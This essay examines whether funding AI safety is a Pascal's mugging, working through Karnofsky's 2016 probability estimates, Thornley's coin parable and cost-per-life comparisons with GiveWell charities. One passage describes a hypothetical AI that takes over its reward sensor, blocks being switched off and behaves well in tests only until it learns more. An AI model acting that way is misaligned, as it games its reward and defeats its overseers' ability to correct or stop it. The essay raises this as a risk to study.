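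He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the risk than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI, as the Institute was now called. Progress in machine learning also weakened his argument about tools, because in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, an agent may be easier to build than a tool. MIRI had also become better run. During 2015, he came to expect powerful AI sooner.

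If experts have no hidden counterarguments, their silence shouldn't count against AI risk, but that doesn't show that the risk is large. GiveWell's early overview, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), comes close to confusing a lack of evidence against the risk with evidence for it. It discusses an open letter, signed by many prominent researchers, that called for work on making AI "robust and beneficial". GiveWell took the letter as a reason for concern if the signatories meant to support research on losing control of AI, and also if they didn't, since that would suggest experts weren't engaging with the question. The letter could have counted against the risk only if the signatories had said publicly that they had looked into it and found it unimportant.

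Karnofsky had also become more willing to trust plans that offer little chance to learn from mistakes. He used to think that good ideas nearly always come from trying something, seeing how it goes and adjusting, but reading history partly changed his mind. Bell Labs had produced great value by aiming at distant goals with very little competition, and the philosopher Jeremy Bentham had used fairly simple logic to reach views on slavery and women's rights that now look far ahead of their time. Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, a summary of the longer document, that he used to be very suspicious of simple arguments with surprising, uncomfortable conclusions, but now thought they deserved serious attention until someone found a flaw.

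Karnofsky acknowledged that two of these changes had driven each other. He trusted effective altruists more partly because they had noticed AI risk early, and he took AI risk more seriously partly because he trusted them more. Other evidence started both changes, but a donor who reasons this way can easily count the same evidence twice.

### The argument in five premises

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, estimated how soon AI might transform the world. In a companion article, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he argued for making the risks a priority. Together the two articles make roughly this argument:

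1. Transformative AI has at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Karnofsky considered this figure moderately robust, and a figure of at least 1% highly robust.
2. Transformative AI could cause a global catastrophe, through misuse or by accident, so the stakes are as high as those of any other cause.
3. Few people, and very few funders, are working to prevent this.
4. Some useful work is possible now.
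5. A philanthropist in Open Philanthropy's position should take large risks when the possible benefits are large enough, in line with hits-based giving.

Open Philanthropy used "transformative AI" to mean AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky also gave more specific tests, and AI that met any one of them would probably count. They included tests such as whether AI could do the work of human scientists in developing a technology that causes such a change, or do most of the full-time jobs that existed in 2016 at a similar cost. Transformative AI wouldn't have to be conscious, or better than people at everything.

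The second premise covers two kinds of danger, misuse and accidents. A dictator or terrorist could misuse AI, or a technology that AI helps to develop, to gain power or do great harm. An accident could happen because a system pursues the goal its designers specified instead of the one they intended. Karnofsky described a future reinforcement learning system that takes control of the sensor reporting its rewards, sets it to the maximum and stops anyone from switching it off. The system might behave well in tests because it hadn't yet learned enough about the world to do this. But he expected AI to do more good than harm, whether or not it became transformative soon.

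He called the stakes "qualitatively higher" than those of the US policy issues Open Philanthropy had considered, and said the difference was large enough to outweigh the discount for a "10% chance that this is relevant in the next 20 years." In a footnote, he acknowledged that a few other causes were comparably important, but he knew of none that were more important.

The comparison with US policy doesn't depend on the astronomical numbers of future people in Bostrom's calculation. Karnofsky had discussed policy changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If one of them is worth $300 billion a year, then transformative AI, after a 90% discount, is equally important if the difference between a good and a bad outcome is worth $3 trillion a year, about 4% of the world economy in 2016. With the more cautious 1%, which is a 99% discount, the difference would have to be $30 trillion a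 year, about 40% of the world economy. A change on the scale of the industrial revolution could plausibly make even that much difference. These calculations leave out the chance of success in either area.

There is good evidence for the third premise. When GiveWell reviewed the field in 2015, MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year, and Elon Musk had given $10 million for research grants. Karnofsky recognised that AI companies might do the work themselves and make Open Philanthropy's contribution unnecessary.

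The fourth premise had worried him most. He used to think AI would change so much before becoming transformative that current technical work would probably be useless. This objection is weaker if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, so the fourth premise depends partly on the first. He had also learned of specific problems that researchers could start on, such as teaching a system what people value, or making it recognise when its surroundings differ from those it trained in. Even if this research failed, it might attract people who would be useful later.

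### How the two probabilities answer the 2011 objection

In 2011 Karnofsky complained that donors used rough estimates without asking how wrong they might be. When he estimated the probability of transformative AI in 2016, he addressed this by stating how confident he was. He was "fairly (not highly) confident" that a maximally thorough investigation would put the probability at 10% or more, and highly confident that the result would be at least 1%.

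He didn't say how confident that was, but suppose that "fairly confident" means 70% and "highly confident" means 95%. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold after investigating, because if she expected to raise her estimate, she should raise it now. The lowest average that fits these figures is

0.70 × 10% + 0.25 × 1% + 0.05 × 0% = 7.25%

Karnofsky's best guess was at least 10%, so on these assumptions he must have thought an investigation might well produce a figure above 10%. The 1% adds only a quarter of a percentage point to the total and is more useful as a limit on how wrong the 10% could be. In his 2011 model of the mugger, the error is as large as the claim, so the true value could easily be zero. In 2016, he thought the true figure was very unlikely to be less than a tenth of his estimate.

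One of Karnofsky's three kinds of evidence was a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom. Researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, but Karnofsky thought that most of them had answered off the cuff. Another kind was estimates of when an affordable computer would match the processing power of a human brain. This might already have happened, but he doubted that reaching that point showed much about AI's abilities.

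Karnofsky gave much more weight to long discussions with three AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three others, they had been listing the kinds of reasoning that people can do but machines could not yet reproduce. The list wasn't obviously long, and many of the problems on it seemed like they might share solutions. Deep learning, the method behind recent advances in image recognition and the board game Go, had proved useful for many different tasks. He thought one to three more breakthroughs of that kind might be enough for transformative AI. Together, the researchers' views pointed to a probability of 10% or more.

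He admitted that there was "no solid basis" for estimating the likelihood of transformative AI and that trying might be futile. He did not expect to find a good reason within six months to put the likelihood below 10%, but thought he might find one within a year. An estimate can stay stable for six months just because new evidence is hard to get. His claim about a maximally thorough investigation is much stronger, and he had less evidence for it.

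### Where Karnofsky denied that this was a Pascal's mugging

Near the end of the background article, Karnofsky explicitly denied that his case was a Pascal's mugging. He recalled that he had opposed spending money on the basis of arguments resembling Pascal's mugging, including some about AI. He still thought it wrong to assign a fairly high probability to something just because nobody can prove that the probability is low. But he considered his own estimate "a markedly different situation", for four reasons.

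His first reason was the amount of work behind the estimate, since he believed Open Philanthropy had explored essentially every available angle. Second, the work could have led him to a lower figure if the researchers had listed more problems, or more varied ones, or had given lower odds. Third, 10% was large enough for him to tell it apart from other probabilities. Before he investigated, it might have seemed about as likely that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years as that transformative AI would be developed, but he gave the former 5% or less. Finally, he thought it would take at least six to twelve months of further work or new information to bring his estimate below 10%.

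These four reasons are good replies to the charges that the probability of transformative AI was tiny, that he had made it up, or that no evidence could change it. The second is particularly useful because it gives critics something to check. But all four are about the arrival of transformative AI. In the 2011 GiveWell article, he had defined a Pascal's mugging by the value claimed for an action, and wrote that a proposal starts to deserve the name when that value is "wildly outside the prior set by life experience". The action here was a grant, or a year of staff time, and he had not estimated what either would achieve.

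The companion article doesn't mention Pascal's mugging. In it, Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy worked in "an expected-value framework" and was interested in "low-probability, high-potential-impact scenarios". By "low" he seems to have meant something like 10%, but someone who read only this article could easily have thought he was making the kind of argument he used to reject. GiveWell's 2015 overview was even closer to that argument, because it gave no overall probability of its own and treated "extreme uncertainty", combined with plausibility and very large stakes, as a reason to prepare.

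Karnofsky's September summary doesn't mention Pascal's mugging either. In the longer document that Open Philanthropy linked to it, he recalled thinking for some time that his main disagreement with MIRI's supporters was over such arguments. He had since found that key staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute rarely used them. They generally expected to give positive reasons for a relatively high probability, though sometimes this meant only "at least 1%". This finding is about how those staff argued and doesn't address the value of Open Philanthropy's grants.

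His later remarks are less direct. He told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring*, that governments and companies have no incentive to worry about "really low-likelihood, super duper worst case outcomes". He was explaining why Open Philanthropy worked on global catastrophic risks in general, including pandemics, but a critic could quote the remark as an admission. In 2021 he published *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays in which he argued that humanity's future is bound to be strange. 80,000 Hours introduced the series as part of the worldview behind Open Philanthropy's grants for the long-term future.

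He came closer to a general denial in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, by which time he was married to Anthropic's president. He said people should care about AI whatever their philosophy, because they may be living through an extraordinary period of history. He disagreed with those who based the case mainly on the number of possible future people. He gave that number some weight, but was wary of taking a figure like 10⁵⁰ literally and treating those people's interests as exactly 10⁵⁰ times as important as saving one life.

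In the same interview he said that less than half of a large pot of money should follow the worldview that puts future generations first. He set this limit directly, without multiplying the value of each worldview by its chance of being right. Like the caps in cluster thinking, the limit keeps a funder from losing everything to a Pascal's mugging, but money within that share could still go to a Pascalian project.

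### What the 10% leaves out

A grant prevents a catastrophe only if transformative AI arrives, the AI would otherwise cause enormous harm, and the grant averts that harm. Karnofsky gave a numerical estimate for only the first of these conditions.

| Step | What Karnofsky wrote in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives within 20 years | At least 10%, and at least 1% with high robustness |
| An accident with it causes a global catastrophe | No number; probably not "a high overall likelihood" |
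| Someone misuses it and causes a global catastrophe | No number |
| Open Philanthropy's grants prevent a catastrophe | No number |

He thought the likelihood of an accident wasn't high, given the precautions he expected people to take, but that it might still be high enough to matter a great deal because of what was at stake. He also thought an accident on this scale was possible only with some kinds of transformative AI. The people he consulted disagreed widely about the size of the risk, and he could imagine changing his own mind significantly within a year.

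The missing probability of catastrophe would have to be very low for the baseline risk to be Pascalian. If transformative AI had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the baseline risk over 20 years would be 1 in 200 with his 10% figure and 1 in 2,000 with his 1%. Even with the 1%, the baseline risk would fall under one in a million only if the chance of catastrophe were below 1 in 10,000. But a large baseline risk doesn't answer the charge by itself, because the charge depends on the probability of making a difference, as the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* points out.

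In 2011 Karnofsky objected to donors who took an optimistic estimate and multiplied it by 10% to be safe. His own 10% discount is better grounded because it is the probability of a particular event that he had investigated. But it accounts only for the chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive in time. Someone who multiplies the stakes only by 10% assumes that transformative AI is certain to cause a catastrophe if it arrives, and that the grants are certain to prevent it.

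### The case judged by the rules of 2011

Karnofsky's first rule in 2011 was that a larger request needs more evidence. In May 2016 he was mostly asking for senior staff time, which he considered scarcer than money, and he wasn't sure that Open Philanthropy would find any very large grants to make that year. He planned a formal review after about a year. The case meets this rule fairly well, since a year of talking to researchers and looking for projects could also show that the cause was poor. The much larger grants that might follow would need better evidence.

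Karnofsky had also told donors to ask how much of the difference between estimates comes from error. Open Philanthropy looked for important causes partly by asking for "the highest imaginable impact" of each, even if it was unlikely. This is a good way to find ideas, but ranking causes by their most extreme scenarios is prone to the optimizer's curse, because these are usually the hardest to check. Karnofsky could name a precedent for a transformation as large as the industrial revolution, but he had much less evidence for judging how badly it might go.

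The evidence is weakest on independence. Karnofsky's three main advisers were close friends whom he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. They and the three researchers who joined them had discussed the problems at length and were writing them up together. If the errors in any two of their estimates have a correlation of 0.5, six such estimates provide only about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The survey and the computing trends came from other sources, but Karnofsky thought they revealed little.

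He acknowledged this weakness, listing the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations. Open Philanthropy therefore asked to talk to 35 AI researchers it didn't already know well, seeking out sceptics in particular, and spoke to 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than expected, and most of those with an opinion seemed broadly supportive. But a few well-known researchers who might have been very sceptical declined to talk, and most of the 25 hadn't given the risks much thought. Their support shows that researchers didn't find the plan absurd, which is weaker evidence than an independent estimate of the probability would be.

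Outsiders couldn't verify the most important evidence, because the researchers hadn't published their list of problems and the conversations were confidential. Karnofsky said he didn't expect to convince readers. The only way he could see for them to reach his view of the open problems was to become experts or build their own close relationships with experts. In 2011 he had hoped that public discussion would keep his intuitions in check, but it could do much less of that when readers had only his summary to discuss.

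The case conflicts with common sense less than it first appears to. Karnofsky pointed out that there had been two comparable transformations in the past 10,000 years, one of them in the past 300. Two in 10,000 years implies a 0.4% chance in a 20-year period, and one in 300 years implies 6.7%. The choice of period therefore changes the prior by a factor of about 17, which illustrates his earlier worry about reference classes. But even starting from 0.4%, reaching 10% requires evidence that favours transformative AI by only about 28 to 1, and reaching 1% requires about 2.5 to 1. This is far weaker than the evidence the mugger would have to produce. The calculation assumes that the next transformation would come from AI, and it doesn't address whether that would be a disaster.

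Karnofsky had partly relaxed his rule about common sense when judging the claim that philanthropists can make AI safer, and was more willing to spend time investigating arguments that sound strange. He still wanted a thorough investigation before acting, and still thought it reasonable for people with little time to support GiveWell's top charities instead.

Karnofsky's last rule was to be sceptical of charities. By 2016 he had become less pessimistic about them in general, partly because visits to their projects had revealed fewer problems than he expected. But he thought work on AI risk could "easily be futile", and could do harm. Publicity about the dangers might lead to exaggerated news stories and premature regulation, or make AI researchers hostile to the subject. He hoped to avoid this by consulting widely and moving carefully before making major grants. GiveWell had found the mistakes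 in the deworming estimate by checking how the figure was calculated. Nobody could do the same for Open Philanthropy's AI grants in 2016, because Karnofsky had not published an estimate of what they would achieve.

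## From the size of the risk to the difference a grant makes

Supporters of AI safety work often answer the Pascalian charge by pointing out that an AI catastrophe is quite likely. In April 2026 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that this answer doesn't work. ("P(doom)" is shorthand for the probability of such a catastrophe.)

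He imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads, or to hell if it lands tails. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for a passer-by's wallet. She thinks there is one chance in a "bajillion" that the stranger can do it, but he reminds her that the coin will decide the fate of ten bajillion people. When she says this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, the stranger replies that it can't be one, because the chance of hell is 50%.

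Nobody should hand over a wallet because of that reply. The baseline risk is high, but the charge of Pascal's mugging is about the probability that handing over the wallet makes a difference, which is tiny. The same is true if the story is about an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth.

Thornley nevertheless thinks that people who work on AI safety have a large enough chance of making a difference. He argues that the outcome is still undecided and that everyone is within about four acquaintances of presidents and the heads of AI companies. One commenter added that politicians and their staff are fairly easy to meet. This argument is weak because people who want the opposite policies are just as close to the same presidents, and because a chance can be far above one in a bajillion and still be only one in ten billion.

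Other readers replied that the argument Thornley criticised is usually about what governments should do. If a catastrophe is likely, a determined government could probably make it much less likely. Thornley agreed that people arguing about governments can leave this assumption unstated, but he thought it was far too doubtful to leave unstated when the argument is about an individual. A foundation with billions of dollars falls between the two, so its chance of making a difference has to be estimated.

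### The three factors

The probability that a programme averts an AI catastrophe is a product of three numbers:

chance of transformative AI × chance that it causes a catastrophe × share of that risk the programme removes

Karnofsky's 10% was an estimate of the first factor. Multiplying it by the 5% chance of catastrophe used as an example earlier gives a baseline risk of 1 in 200. A programme that removes a hundredth of this risk has a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and one that removes a millionth has a 1 in 200 million chance. People who reply that the risk is high haven't addressed the last factor, which is how much of the risk a programme removes.

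A donor can also work backwards from what other charities achieve. At $5,000 per life, saving all 8 billion people now alive would cost $40 trillion. A $1 billion programme therefore matches those charities if it has a 1 in 40,000 chance of saving everyone. Dividing that chance by the baseline risk gives the share of the risk the programme has to remove.

| Baseline risk | Share that $1 billion must remove to break even |
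|---|---|
| 10% | 0.025% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.05% | 5% |

The last row combines Karnofsky's more cautious 1% with the same 5% chance of catastrophe.

### A lower bound for $1 billion

The best-known estimate of the whole product comes from *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), which argues that effects on the far future matter most in today's largest decisions. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century at 0.1% or more, which they considered highly conservative because expert judgements tended to fall between 1% and 10%. They also estimated that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Multiplying the two, the spending would lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000.

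A 1 in 100,000 chance of saving 8 billion people is worth 80,000 expected lives, so a $1 billion AI programme that achieved it would spend $12,500 per life. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the average cost of saving a life through its 2022–2024 grants at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for vaccination incentives and $5,500 for bed nets. At $5,000 per life, $1 billion would save 200,000 people, 2.5 times as many as the AI programme. If only present people count, the AI programme is therefore less cost-effective than these grants at the lower bound, though it comes surprisingly close.

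The AI programme comes closer still if the donor compares it with GiveWell's least cost-effective grants instead of its average ones. GiveWell illustrates the difference with a hypothetical in which the Against Malaria Foundation saves 200 lives with its first $1 million of nets, at $5,000 each, and 250 with the next $2 million, at $8,000 each. In notes to its 2023 recommendations, GiveWell estimated that its average grant saved a life for $5,000 and its last grant for about $7,500. It also estimated $9,000 per life for vaccination incentives in one Nigerian state, which it rated six times as cost-effective as its cash benchmark, and $14,000 for nets in Chad, which it rated 5.5 times as cost-effective. GiveWell's threshold is now six times the benchmark, though it expects most of what it funds to do much better. A programme that only just qualifies might therefore cost nearly as much per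 life as the AI programme.

Two details make the AI figure look better than it should. GiveWell's top charities mainly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. Greaves and MacAskill's "catastrophe" includes outcomes that they consider as bad as extinction but that many people would survive, such as a dictator using AI to stay in power forever. Counting each of these outcomes as 8 billion deaths exaggerates the number of present lives at stake.

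### When the case needs future generations

Greaves and MacAskill did include future people. Their most cautious estimate was 10¹⁴ future lives, which is ten billion people per century for a million years. On that estimate, the $1 billion programme saves an expected billion lives, at $1 each. On their main estimate of 10²⁴, every $100 saves an expected trillion lives.

The programme can compete with GiveWell's charities with far fewer future people at stake. At the lower bound, it matches $5,000 per life if 20 billion people are at stake instead of 8 billion. At ten billion lives per century, the other 12 billion would be born within about 120 years, so the donor has to care about people who don't exist yet, but only about the next few generations. If the baseline risk is 1% instead of 0.1%, she doesn't have to count future people at all, because the programme saves 800,000 present people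 at $1,250 each.

This matters for the charge of Pascal's mugging because the largest estimates rely on claims about settling other planets, or about humanity becoming almost perfectly safe after a dangerous period. Thorstad accepts that work for the far future may well have a chance of success substantially above Monton's threshold of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, particularly when the work is judged collectively. But he argues that the best scenarios also depend on many radical claims, and that the combined probability can easily fall below the threshold. A case based on people alive today and their great-grandchildren doesn't need those claims.

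Greaves and MacAskill made similar estimates for asteroids and pandemics. Counting only present lives gives very different results for the three.

| Programme | Cost | Chance that it prevents extinction | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | $12,500 |
| NASA's asteroid survey, up to 2012 | $71 million | 1 in 2.8 billion | $25 million |
| Stronger healthcare systems against pandemics | $250 billion | 1 in 2.2 million | $69 million |

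The asteroid and pandemic figures leave out everyone saved from disasters smaller than extinction, so they understate how much those programmes help people now alive. Kaas's rough estimate for asteroid tracking was $10,000 per life saved. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that an impact by an asteroid 10 km wide has only a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that warning would let humanity remove only 5% of that chance. Together, these assumptions make the benefit 2,000 times smaller.

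AI does best in the table because its inputs are much larger, but those inputs also have the least data behind them. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledged that they had no hard quantitative evidence for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. They also gave an example of inputs that would defeat their argument, in which the risk is 0.001% and $1 billion removes 0.001% of it. The programme's chance of success would then be one in ten billion, and the $1 billion would save, in expectation, less than one person now alive. They thought figures this low unreasonable but admitted that others disagree.

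### One grant or the whole programme

Few grants are close to $1 billion. If the benefit is proportional to the money, a $1 million grant has a 1 in 100 million chance of averting a catastrophe. It saves 80 lives in expectation, still at $12,500 each, so the size of the grant makes no difference to a donor who maximises expected value. But a donor who ignores any probability below one in a million would approve the $1 billion programme and reject each of the thousand $1 million grants that make it up. The smallest grant she could approve would be $100 million.

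Greaves and MacAskill think that proportional scaling is roughly right. They expect the first grants to do the most good. If AI safety work were instead useless below some minimum size, proportional scaling would overstate what a small grant achieves. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* cited diminishing returns to criticise an estimate that divided the field's chance of success by the number of researchers. The commenter thought 500 researchers would have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would have, so one more researcher adds less than the average. Likewise, a new grant adds less than the average grant in a field that has grown. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with a strong focus on AI risk, and it spent less than $30 million a year on that work.

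A small donor may not be paying for the project she chooses. GiveWell reports the impact of its grants rather than of individual donations because a gift to one charity often leads GiveWell to send its own money to another. If a large funder of AI safety work also redirects its money in response to gifts, her donation has the effect of the last grant the funder makes.

Yudkowsky pointed out in 2013 that a tiny share per dollar is normal for a large project and doesn't make it Pascalian. One of Thornley's readers illustrated this with a variant of the coin story, in which a huge number of separate payments would together guarantee heaven for everyone. Someone who refuses each payment because it is so unlikely to matter lets everyone go to hell.

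Safety work in other fields also consists of many small contributions. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives the example of an airline pilot who plans before every flight for an engine failure. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flying hours, and these failures cause a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Planning for any one flight has an even smaller chance of saving anyone, but most people would call it good practice.

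A contribution can have a tiny chance of helping either because it is a small part of something that works or because the whole idea probably doesn't work. A $6 bed net has about one chance in 900 of saving a life, but a million nets will almost certainly save about a thousand lives. If Pascal's mugger has no magic powers, a million people could hand him their wallets without saving anyone.

AI grants fall between these two cases. At Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound, combining a thousand grants raises the chance of success from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000. That is still one-fiftieth of the 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world that Yudkowsky required of a long-term project. The combined grants would meet his threshold only if the baseline risk were 5% and $1 billion still removed 1% of it.

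It therefore seems better to judge the whole programme when deciding whether AI safety work is Pascalian, and the individual grant when deciding whether to spend the next million dollars there. Applying a probability threshold to each grant would rule out pilots' plans too. But someone who judges the programme has to show that the combined effort has a real chance of success, and adding more grants to the list isn't enough to show that.

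Greaves and MacAskill were less confident about individuals. A gift of $10,000 has a 1 in 10 billion chance of averting a catastrophe, and they found hardly any everyday decisions that depend on such small odds. The closest example was wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they doubted that people wear one for that reason. They tentatively trusted their judgement that society should act and distrusted their intuitions about very small chances.

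### Voting as a comparison

Voting is a more familiar action with a very small chance of deciding something important. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* puts the chance that one vote decides an election at about k/n, where n is the number of voters and k is between 1 and 10, depending on how close the race is. With 100 million voters, the chance is between 1 in 100 million, the same as for the $1 million grant, and 1 in 10 million.

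Suppose the better party would do $100 more good for each of 200 million people, or $20 billion in total. A 1 in 100 million chance of deciding the election is then worth $200, which easily justifies an hour spent voting. In a country with twice as many people and voters, the chance halves and the benefit doubles, so the vote is worth the same. A commenter on the post concluded that a chance isn't Pascalian, however small it is, if solid evidence supports it.

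The comparison with voting shows that a 1 in 100 million chance is not too small to act on, but not that a grant's chance is that large. Researchers can estimate a vote's chance of deciding an election from how often past elections were close and how many votes it takes to win. But nobody knows how many grants it takes to prevent an AI catastrophe, or whether any number would be enough.

### Grants that raise the risk

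A grant can make a catastrophe more likely. Karnofsky warned in 2016 that it would be "easy to do harm while trying to do good" in this field. He feared that paying people to discuss the misuse of AI would give them a reason to seek as much attention as possible, which might lead governments to regulate too early and so drive research underground or abroad. He also thought that funding a line of research that leading scientists didn't support could discredit the whole subject. Research intended to make AI systems reliable may also make them more useful and so speed up their development.

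Let p be the probability that a programme improves the outcome, given that it changes the outcome at all. If the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, the net effect is the original estimate multiplied by p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The table applies this to Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound as if their 1 in 100,000 covered changes in either direction.

| Chance that the change is for the better | Net expected lives saved by $1 billion | Cost per present life |
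|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 90% | 64,000 | $15,600 |
| 75% | 40,000 | $25,000 |
| 60% | 16,000 | $62,500 |
| 51% | 1,600 | $625,000 |
| 40% | −16,000 | none; the programme costs lives |

A modest risk of harm raises the cost per life only slightly, but the cost rises steeply as p approaches 50%. If the baseline risk is 1%, every cost in the table is a tenth of the figure shown, and the programme matches $5,000 per life when p is about 63%.

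Counting future generations changes this. With 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, a programme with a 51% chance of helping saves a life in expectation for about $50, which is a hundred times better than GiveWell's charities. If the chance is 49%, it does as much expected harm. A donor who relies on these numbers is betting on a small difference between two guesses, much like a victim who pays the mugger because he is slightly more likely to kill people if she refuses than if she pays.

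Greaves and MacAskill answered that research aimed at making AI safer is surely more likely to help than to backfire. They contrasted funding it with a trivial choice, such as where to go shopping, whose distant effects are equally unpredictable either way. Their reply supports a p above 50%, but it doesn't establish 63%. Specialists also disagree about which work helps. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) predicts that some people's work will do more harm than good, but reports that "everyone seems to disagree on whose work exactly."

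Open Philanthropy tried to improve its odds of success by consulting widely, involving technical experts, and preferring work that would be useful in many different futures. These precautions are sensible, but it is hard to tell whether they worked, because a grant that slightly raised the risk would look the same afterwards as one that slightly lowered it.

### Published estimates since 2023

Several people have since published estimates with explicit inputs. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* (2023) measures work in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million chance of an existential catastrophe. Its main model starts with 350 people working on AI safety and assumes that 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. One more career then averts 49 microdooms, or about 390,000 expected deaths among people now alive. If a career costs $5 million in salary and support, the cost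 per expected life saved is $13. Greaves and MacAskill's figure is nearly a thousand times higher.

The post calls its own models "extremely naive". The 49 microdooms fit a curve on which every doubling of the workforce removes the same amount of risk, about 1.2 percentage points. On that curve, the first 350 people had already lowered the risk by about 10 percentage points, half of what 100,000 could achieve, which is very hard to believe. The result also depends heavily on the size of the field. The 2026 estimates put the number of people working on AI safety at about 2,000, and at that size an extra career averts only about 9 microdooms on the same curve. A commenter on the post argued that such estimates are already hard to make in global health, and distrusted very high ones for AI even more.

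*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) offers a calculator that lets readers choose their own inputs. The input Hazem trusted least was how much safety research helps, which he said nobody had measured. He used an online commenter's suggestion that each doubling of total research effort removes 5–10% of the remaining risk. On that assumption, another $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk, as Greaves and MacAskill supposed, if the field had already spent $7–14 billion. The 5–10% and 1% figures are both guesses, so their agreement at some level of spending is not much evidence for either.

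In May 2026 Hazem added a correction. He had attributed a 0.75% probability of an AI catastrophe to the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose actual estimate was 25%, so this input was too low by a factor of 33. He had used an AI model to find sources and had probably not checked the number, and he thought other figures in the post were likely to be wrong too.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones asks how much a whole country should spend. He starts from the value Americans place on their own safety, which implies that they would each pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. For a risk spread over twenty years, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases he modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified, even with no value placed on future generations.

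This test is much easier to pass than a donor's. Paying $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death values a life at $10 million, or 2,000 times what GiveWell's charities need to save one. In Jones's baseline case, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.75%. If that is American GDP, about $30 trillion, and everyone in the world benefits, each life saved costs $1.5 million.

| Estimate | Main inputs | Cost per present life |
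|---|---|---|
| Microdooms post | 350 workers; 100,000 would remove 20 percentage points of risk; $5 million per career | $13 |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 0.1% risk; $1 billion removes 1% of it | $12,500 |
| Jones, baseline case | 1% risk; about $30 trillion removes a quarter of it | $1.5 million |

The highest figure is more than 100,000 times the lowest, mostly because the estimates differ on how much risk a given amount of money or work removes. A rich government could justify the spending at any of these figures. Even if the United States counted only its own 340 million people, Greaves and MacAskill's programme would save an American life for about $290,000. A donor who could give to GiveWell's charities instead would find the spending worthwhile only at the microdooms figure, unless she also counted future generations.

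Funders have less evidence than the table suggests. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which the charity adviser SoGive commissioned, reviews ways to set a standard for such grants. It says randomised trials are impossible and recommends estimating intermediate results and checking whether the figures are sensible. A funder can count the researchers it has trained, for example, but still has to guess how much each one lowers the risk. *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*, in which the donors' organisation Founders Pledge announced its recommendation of four organisations working on AI, gives no cost-effectiveness figure.

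In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving lowered its standard for global health and wellbeing grants to one year of healthy life for every $100. The announcement describes Coefficient Giving's AI work as growing rapidly but sets no comparable standard for it. Assuming the average person has 40 healthy years left, a $1 billion AI programme would meet the health standard if it had a 1 in 32,000 chance of saving everyone now alive. That probability is about three times Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound.

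## Whether the probabilities and stakes are well supported

A donor could accept that a 1 in 32,000 chance of saving everyone now alive is far higher than the odds on the mugger's promise, and still object that nobody has given good reasons for the number. People also make this objection when they call an argument a Pascal's mugging. Thorstad has raised it against both the probabilities in the argument and the value of the future that AI safety work would protect.

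### The nontrivial probability gambit

Thorstad mainly argues against the "time of perils" hypothesis, the claim that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. The largest estimates of the value of preventing extinction depend on a demanding version of it, in which the risk is something like 10–20% this century, falls by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000 within a few centuries, and then stays low for a million years or more.

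Defenders of such claims often reply that 1% of an enormous benefit is still enormous. In his December 2025 essay, Thorstad calls this reply the nontrivial probability gambit and complains that it does nothing to show the claims are plausible or well supported.

One problem with appealing to a vast and happy future is that a critic can always respond with a terrible one. Thorstad, for example, invents a dictator called Carol who tortures everyone for a very long time. Answering with a kind ruler called Darryl doesn't help, because the critic can invent another tyrant. Someone has to argue that one story is more likely than another, and people who make this appeal don't do that.

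He also thinks 1% is the wrong starting probability. At most a hundred competing scenarios can each have a 1% chance, and people can describe many more than a hundred detailed futures. Anyone who wants to give one of them more than a trivial probability has to supply evidence for it.

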